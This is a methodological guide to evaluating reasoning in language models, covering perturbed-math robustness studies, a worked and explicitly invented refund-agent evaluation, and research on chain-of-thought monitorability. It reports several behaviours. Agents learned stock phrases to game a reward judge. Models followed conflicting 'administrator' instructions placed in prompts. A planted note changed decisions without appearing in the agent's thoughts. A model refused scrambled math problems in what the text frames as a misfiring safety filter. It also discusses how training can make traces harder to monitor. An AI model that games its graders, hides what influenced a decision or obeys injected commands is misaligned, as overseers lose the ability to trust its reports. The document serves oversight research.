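Claude's drop came mostly from refusals, which are not evidence about its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attack.

Much of the open models' difficulty was probably in decoding the text. Even Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. Having the model write out the decoded problem before solving it would show whether it failed at decoding or at mathematics.

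The length limit also affected the results, because responses that reached 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Some models might have scored higher if allowed more tokens. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on one grid task without solving any problems.

Misleading context still makes stronger models less accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to write plausible hints that mislead a solver, often by starting a half-true line of argument. These hints lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about four to five points. These drops are much smaller than those GSM-Symbolic reported in 2024, but the hints are a different kind of test because they point to a wrong approach.

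### A graded test

In August 2026, Golsefid tested seven kinds of change at up to five levels of severity, using the 100 original questions from GSM-Symbolic. The main score, called stability, gives more weight to larger changes in the text:

stability = Σ cᵢmᵢ / Σ mᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and mᵢ is the share of the text that changed. Suppose a model answers correctly after changes of 0.1 and 0.2 but fails after a change of 0.5. Its accuracy is 67%, but its stability is 0.3/0.8, or 38%.

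The table shows stability for each kind of change, with ordinary accuracy in the first row:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Rewording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Spelling errors and noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
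| Longer context | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

All four models are older, but the two strongest already lost almost no performance when the wording, layout or amount of irrelevant text changed. This stability tells us less about how models handle conflicting instructions, because a short command can do more harm than a long, harmless paragraph.

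Golsefid also reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original questions. o4-mini's original accuracy was 0.98, so its threshold is about 0.78. Its accuracy fell below this at level 5 for conflicting instructions and level 3 for unanswerable questions, and never for the other changes. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 for irrelevant sentences.

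The conflicting instructions ranged from mild suggestions to commands presented as coming from an administrator. They were in the same prompt as the problem, so a model that obeyed them may have reasoned well but followed the wrong instruction. Obeying such instructions is a serious weakness if they come from an untrusted document, but it does not necessarily mean the model is weak at mathematics.

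For unanswerable questions, the correct response was to point out the problem. Average scores depended heavily on what was wrong with the question:

| Problem with the question | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 0.92–0.95 |
| Invented evidence | 0.78–0.90 |
| A value that nobody can know yet | 0.36–0.74 |
| An invented person or thing | 0.33–0.67 |
| An impossible premise | 0.07–0.47 |

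On problems with impossible premises, the three larger models scored only 0.07 to 0.08, usually because they did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, scored 0.47. The prompt instructed every model to return a final number, which may have made them less likely to flag the impossible premise. But that can't fully explain the low scores, because the same models nearly always flagged missing information.

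These five types are numbered as levels 1 to 5, but not in order of severity. Golsefid's overall accuracy curve drops sharply at level 5, largely because that level contains the impossible premises. Numbering the types differently would move the drop, so it is not evidence of a general breaking point.

### Variants of olympiad problems

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, applies similar changes to harder mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict, partly from the model's internal activations, whether the model will also solve variants of it. A model counts as non-robust on a problem if it fails most of the variants. The organizers leave out cases where the model does not reliably solve the original problem, which reduces the selection problem described above.

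Štefánik and colleagues published examples of large drops on single problems. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30% after typing errors, and Qwen3.5 from 100% to 10% when the variant had no solution.

The organizers chose these examples to show that variants can mislead strong models, so the examples don't show how large a typical drop is. The percentages are round, so each version was probably run about ten times. If so, a difference as large as 60% against 30% would arise by chance more than a third of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The fall from 100% to 10%, which again involves a question with no answer, is the strongest example because it would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0001).

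An early baseline predicted robustness from signs of the model's uncertainty while it reasoned. On a small validation set, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that robust and fragile solutions differ in ways that aren't visible in the final answer.

### Comparing the traces as well as the answers

The written reasoning can also change between a problem and its variant. To compare the two traces, an evaluator can replace their numbers with the template's variables. The steps 12 × 8, 96 − 70 and 26 ÷ 2 become t × r, t × r − s and (t × r − s) ÷ b. If the variant's trace reads 11 × 9, 99 − 71 and 28 ÷ 4, it uses the same method. The evaluator should also check each step for errors, ideally without knowing which trace came from the original problem.

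| Answer to the variant | Reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Same method, sound | The model handled the change |
| Right | Different method, sound | The model knows more than one way to solve it |
| Right | Unsound | It recalled the answer, repaired an error silently or was lucky |
| Wrong | Same method, wrong calculation | Arithmetic slip |
| Wrong | Same method, but the variant needs another | Familiar method applied by habit |
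| Wrong | Uses an irrelevant fact | Distraction |

When a model's reasoning changes but its answer doesn't, the change is often harmless, as when the model halves 96 and 70 before subtracting instead of after. A model may switch between methods at random, so the evaluator should first compare several traces of the original problem. If the method differs in 15% of repeated runs and in 18% of comparisons with a variant, changing the problem probably had little effect on the method.

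It is more worrying if the answer stays correct but the reasoning becomes unsound. Suppose a model given the potter's version writes "12 + 8 = 20 mugs" and then answers 13. The answer does not follow from that step, and the model may have recalled it from the bakery problem. Changing the numbers is a good next test. If the potter sells 72 mugs and the model still answers 13, memorization becomes much more likely. If it correctly answers 12 despite another bad step, it is probably doing some of the calculation without writing it down.

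Answer accuracy alone can hide this kind of decline. In the 200-problem example, suppose 171 of the 180 correct original answers had sound reasoning, but only 144 of the 168 correct variant answers did. Accuracy fell by 6 points, while the share of problems with a correct answer and sound reasoning fell by 13.5 points, from 85.5% to 72%. The paired test also works for this stricter measure if "correct" is replaced with "correct and sound".

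Trace length is also worth comparing. A model that needs five times as many tokens to reach the same answer has kept its accuracy, but it may fail under a tighter token limit.

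## Running and reporting a complete evaluation

An online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy and the customer's messages, and then approves or refuses. The shop's staff want to review its decisions by reading its thoughts. To find out whether they can, an evaluator gives the agent 50 test requests, each producing an episode with 20 thoughts. The example and its results are invented, but the calculations apply to any evaluation of this kind.

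### From the claim to the measures

The evaluator first writes down the claim that the results should support. "The agent reasons well" is too vague to test. If staff review refunds by reading the agent's thoughts, for example, they need those thoughts to state the facts of the case correctly and to give the reasons that decided it, and the evaluator should test these two requirements separately.

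The evaluator also sets a limit before seeing any results: the thoughts are accurate enough for review if no more than 15% of them misstate something the agent has seen. The evaluation then needs five measures:

| Question | Measure | What the evaluator counts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision right? | The refund recorded in the shop's database, compared with a checked answer | 50 decisions |
| Do the thoughts match what the agent has seen? | An LLM judge, with hand labels to measure its errors | 1,000 thoughts |
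| Did the reasoning decide the case? | A swapped thought just before the decision | 50 decisions |
| Do the thoughts mention what influenced the decision? | A planted note that the customer spends a lot | Decisions that the note changes |
| Does accuracy survive a changed request? | One variant of each request | 50 pairs |

### Correcting the judge

The judge reads every thought along with the log up to that point. Two annotators independently label five random thoughts from each episode, 250 in all, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator records their Cohen's kappa before they discuss any disagreements. These are the final labels:

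| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed thought | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound thought | 22 | 198 | 220 |

The judge therefore catches 80% of flawed thoughts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Evaluators should use a separate pilot set to adjust the judge's prompt.

Across all 1,000 thoughts, the judge flags 180, or 18%. As before, the two error rates can correct this figure, because the flags are a mix of caught errors and false alarms. If π is the true share of flawed thoughts, then

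0.18 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π),

which gives

π = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 0.114.

About 114 thoughts are flawed. The judge catches 91 of them and misses 23, and it also wrongly flags 89 sound thoughts. A staff member who opened a flagged thought would find a real error only about half the time.

The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate because most thoughts are sound. If the true rate were 7%, the estimate would be 15%, and if it were 13%, the estimate would be 7%. The formula can give a negative number, for example when the judge flags only 8% of thoughts. A negative estimate may be due to chance, or it may mean that the judge's error rates on the labelled sample don't apply to the other thoughts.

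### Allowing for repeated thoughts from one episode

An agent that misreads a delivery date in its third thought will probably repeat the mistake later. Twenty thoughts from one episode therefore carry less information than 20 thoughts from different episodes. The within-episode correlation, ρ, measures how much less. It is 0 if thoughts from the same episode are no more alike than thoughts from different ones, and 1 if every thought in an episode gets the same verdict. With k episodes of m thoughts each, the equivalent number of independent thoughts is

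n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.2 for the judge's flags, the 1,000 thoughts carry as much information as about 208 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)).

The standard error of the 18% flag rate is then √(0.18 × 0.82 / 208), or 2.7 percentage points, instead of the 1.2 points that 1,000 independent thoughts would give. Dividing by 0.70 to correct for the judge's errors raises it to 3.8 points. The 95% interval for the share of flawed thoughts is about 4% to 19%.

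The judge's error rates are also estimates, and including their uncertainty widens the interval to roughly 2% to 21%. This calculation treats the labelled thoughts as separate from the 1,000 thoughts being evaluated, although they are among them. A bootstrap avoids that assumption. The evaluator draws 50 episodes at random, allowing repeats, recalculates everything, including the judge's error rates, and does this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The evaluator has to draw whole episodes because drawing single thoughts would ignore the correlation within episodes.

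Collecting more thoughts from the same episodes would hardly help. Forty thoughts from each of the 50 episodes would be equivalent to 227 independent thoughts, while 20 from each of 100 episodes would be equivalent to 417. With ρ at 0.2, 50 episodes can never provide the equivalent of more than 250 independent thoughts, however long the episodes are.

The hand labels alone give an estimate of 12% flawed thoughts (30 of 250). If the labels are as correlated as the judge's flags, the 95% interval is about 7% to 17%. This is narrower than the judge's interval, even though the judge scored four times as many thoughts, so the main figure here should come from the hand labels. The judge is more useful for later runs that nobody has time to label in full, provided a small new sample shows its error rates still hold.

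### Interventions, hints and variants

For the trace intervention, the evaluator writes a near-copy of each request with the opposite correct decision. For example, the customer returns a parcel on day 25 of a 30-day refund period in one version and on day 35 in the other. Just before the agent decides, the evaluator replaces its last thought with the one the agent wrote for the near-copy. The decision follows the swapped thought in 36 of 50 cases. The other 14 are ambiguous until the evaluator reads what the agent wrote next. When the evaluator reruns the last step with the original thought in place, two decisions change.

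The evaluator then adds the note about the customer's spending, which is irrelevant under the refund policy. With the note added, 14 refusals become approvals, and the model mentions the note in its thoughts in six of those cases, or 43%. Three refusals also become approvals when the evaluator reruns the original requests without the note. If three of the 14 changes were due to chance and the model didn't mention the note in any of those three, the corrected rate would be 6/11, or 55%.

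Finally, the agent decides 40 of the original requests correctly but only 34 of the variants. It decides nine requests correctly only in their original form and three only as variants, and the exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.15.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40 of 50 (80%) | 67% to 89% |
| Flawed thoughts, hand labels | 30 of 250 (12%) | 7% to 17% |
| Flawed thoughts, judge | 18% flagged, 11.4% after correction | 2% to 21% |
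| Decisions that follow a swapped thought | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58% to 83% |
| Changed decisions whose thoughts mention the note | 6 of 14 (43%) | 21% to 67% |
| Drop in accuracy on variants | 12 points | −1 to 25 points |

The evaluator could state the result like this: "In these 50 episodes, about one thought in eight misstated something the agent had seen. We can't conclude that the true rate is below our 15% limit. The last thought before a decision usually influenced it, but when a note about the customer's spending changed the decision, the thoughts often did not mention the note. Staff should not assume the thoughts contain every reason for a refund. Accuracy may be lower on reworded or altered requests, but 50 pairs are too few to tell."

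### Why the measures should stay separate

Averaging these results would hide which part of the agent needs fixing and could count the same property several times. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) scored seven models on four sets of questions with six measures. Besides accuracy, these included consistency, which was how often three runs gave the same answer, and robustness, which was how often a correct answer survived rewording. Efficiency combined accuracy with a penalty for length, and stability was the similarity of the traces from repeated runs. For local coherence, a small entailment model checked whether each sentence contradicted the one before it.

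These are the correlations with accuracy across the 28 combinations of model and question set:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.93 |
| Efficiency | 0.92 |
| Robustness | 0.63 |
| Stability | 0.57 |
| Local coherence | −0.08 |

Part of this dependence on accuracy comes from how the scores are defined. A wrong answer has an efficiency of zero whatever its length, and the robustness score covers only questions that the model first answered correctly. When Şenol and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between consistency and efficiency fell from 0.87 to 0.15, and the correlation between robustness and efficiency fell from 0.57 to about zero. An equal-weight average of the six scores therefore gives two-thirds of its weight to measures that depend on the final answer. This is probably why six of the seven weighting schemes they tried ranked the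 models in the same order.

Local coherence had no significant correlation with any other measure, and Şenol and colleagues conclude that it adds information that accuracy does not. However, a measure that is mostly noise would also show no correlation. Phi-2, the least accurate model, had the highest coherence score. Any one-sentence response receives the maximum score, and the score cannot detect contradictions between distant sentences. The sample is also small. The 95% interval for the correlation with accuracy runs from −0.44 to 0.29, and the 28 combinations are not independent because they reuse the same models and questions. The result is a good reason to report coherence separately, but it is weak evidence that this score measures coherence well.

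The study also shows that results can depend heavily on the program that extracts the answers. An early version searched for the correct answer anywhere in the response, so it could find the option "D" in the word "drastic" and the number 5 in "25". It also compared whole responses to measure consistency, so "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as different answers. Correcting these faults made the answer-based measures correlate much more closely and removed most of the differences between the rankings.

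Some scores still look wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered only 55% of the GSM8K questions correctly, although Golsefid measured 89% for it on 100 questions from the same dataset. Şenol and colleagues limited most models to 256 tokens per response, but raised the limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash because it ran out of tokens before answering. Truncated solutions may well explain GPT-4o-mini's score too, which readers could not suspect if the paper had left out the token limits.

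### What each level of evidence supports

Nwadike and colleagues recommend that every claim about reasoning state its level of evidence. The refund evaluation has results at each level:

| Level | What the evaluator reports | Refund example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Final answers only | 80% of decisions correct | A claim about success on these tasks |
| 1 | Traces, but no test of them | 20 thoughts per episode | A description of the traces, such as their length |
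| 2 | A check of the steps | 12% of thoughts flawed | A claim about how often the steps are sound |
| Addition to level 2 | Trace interventions | 72% of decisions follow a swapped thought | A claim that the reasoning influences decisions |

They propose two scores for level 2. The step validity rate is the share of steps in a trace that pass the check, averaged over traces. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step passes. If grounded thoughts count as passes, the step validity rate for the refund agent is 88%.

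The refund evaluation can't provide a verified solution rate. The annotators labelled only five thoughts per episode, and the judge raises too many false alarms to assess whole episodes in their place. With a 10% false-alarm rate per thought, it would pass only about 12% of flawless episodes if its mistakes were independent. Annotators would have to label whole episodes to measure the rate.

For the interventions, the corresponding score is the share of edits that change the answer in the expected way. Nwadike and colleagues also suggest measuring accuracy at several limits on trace length, to show whether a model finishes easy problems sooner. If the refund agent had to decide after 5, 10 or 20 thoughts and was right 30%, 60% and 80% of the time, its average accuracy would be 57%. The curve of accuracy against trace length is more useful than this average, which depends on the limits chosen.

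The levels help prevent overclaiming, but "level 2" covers evidence of very different quality. It includes both proof checkers and LLM judges, although Nwadike and colleagues say evaluators should treat judges as weaker evidence. The levels also don't cover verbalization. The refund agent's thoughts could pass every check and influence every decision but still leave out the customer's spending.

### When a measure becomes a training target

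Suppose the shop's developer trains the agent with a reward for each thought that the judge passes. Afterwards, the judge flags 11% of new thoughts, down from 18%. The old correction gives (0.11 − 0.10) / 0.70, so only 1.4% of thoughts seem flawed.

The annotators label another 250 thoughts and find that 28 are flawed, or 11.2%, so training has barely reduced the errors. The judge now misses most of them, catching only five of the 28. VAGEN's agents similarly learned stock sentences that scored well with the judge used to reward them.

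The new labels exposed the problem because they were not used in training. A held-out check must not be used in the reward or to choose between versions, since picking the best of 20 training runs by the judge's score also selects for errors the judge misses. It should also be a different kind of check from the judge. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that when evaluators come from the same model family, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Human labels or a state log would be more independent than a new prompt for the same judge.

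Some developers avoid scoring traces during training for this reason. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued this practice. OpenAI also tries to avoid scoring traces but found that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that the traces had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. It still expects that enough training pressure on traces would make them less useful.

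Redwood Research, an outside group, also reviewed OpenAI's analysis. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had. A developer has an interest in finding that its own mistake did no harm, so an outside review adds more than another internal test would.

Rewards on traces are not always harmful. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* presents a framework for predicting their effect. When the text that scores well also helps the model reach a correct output, training reinforces useful reasoning. Experiments with several pairs of rewards supported the framework's predictions on two tasks, one involving backdoors in code and the other tracking a series of coin flips.

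*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for traces that are informative about the model's own output. The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. A reader who considers the refund agent equally likely to approve or refuse has 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the agent's thoughts makes one decision 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the thoughts supplied 0.53 bits.

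A trace could earn this reward by stating the decision without explaining it, so a higher score would not prove that the trace had become more faithful. Tests outside the reward give better evidence. Bakker and Anwar trained three models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring, and monitoring improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, monitors and probes also became better at predicting unsafe responses.

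### How ordinary training changes traces

Training can change traces even when nobody scores them. Researchers often describe this as a change in monitorability, roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing or about to do, here by reading its trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Traces can become more informative during this training, but the gains depend strongly on the training data.

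Recent evidence about the most capable models is less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examined two indirect indicators: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their traces look like (controllability). Models could do more without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text after their initial training or had certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the indicators imperfect but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

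This is more pessimistic than OpenAI's December 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability and that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. The two results don't directly conflict, because the earlier study tested monitors on existing models, while the later one used indirect indicators to judge where monitorability is heading. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also sees a decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

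A result such as the refund agent's 72% therefore applies to one version of one model and may not hold after an update.

### What developers report

Developers publish some of these measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's November 2026 card for those two versions of Claude. The card covers controllability of the chain of thought and "verbalized grader awareness", which concerns traces that mention being graded. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-6 Astra that monitorability decreased. These measures are useful when monitoring a model for misbehaviour, but they don't show how many of its reasoning steps are correct.

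Researchers from several AI companies and other organizations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should consider how their decisions affect traces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standard evaluations whose results developers would publish with each model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the traces add to detection. It also proposes that developers give outsiders access to traces. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that each indicator was reported by at least one company, but none reported all four.

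Shared tests would make the figures easier to compare. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's datasets along with code for its main score, g-mean², which is the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it passes. The refund judge would score 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72, while a judge that flagged everything would score zero. The release also includes a method that makes intervention results less sensitive to cases dominated by noise, such as the refund decisions that change when the evaluator simply reruns them.

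### What a report must disclose

Results depend on whether the evaluator saw full traces, because some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model. If the summary drops the sentence about the customer's spending, the evaluator will count an omission that the agent did not make. Results from summaries describe what a user can see, and should not be compared with results from full traces.

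This checklist uses the refund evaluation as an example:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and limit, and when the evaluator set them | No more than 15% of thoughts misstate what the agent has seen; set before the first run |
| Model and settings | Exact version, dates of the runs, reasoning setting, temperature, token limit and tools |
| Access to the trace | Full thoughts, or a summary and who produced it |
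| Training on traces | Whether the developer used the traces, the judge or a similar score in training or to choose a version; "unknown" if it has not said |
| Tasks | How the evaluator chose the 50 requests, near-copies and variants, and who checked the answers |
| Prompts | Full text for the agent and the judge, including the wording of the planted note |
| Classifier | The judge's version; 24 of 30 flawed thoughts caught and 22 of 220 sound ones flagged; results from a second classifier, since the choice can change the rate |
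| Human labels | The guide, the number of annotators, and the table of their agreement before discussion |
| Exclusions | The number of refusals, cut-off responses, unreadable answers and "uncertain" labels, and how the evaluator scored each |
| Results | Raw counts for every measure, with the judge's figure before and after correction |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from resampling whole episodes, the within-episode correlation, and the number of repeated runs |
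| Level of evidence | Level 2 with interventions; people checked 250 thoughts and a judge checked all 1,000 |
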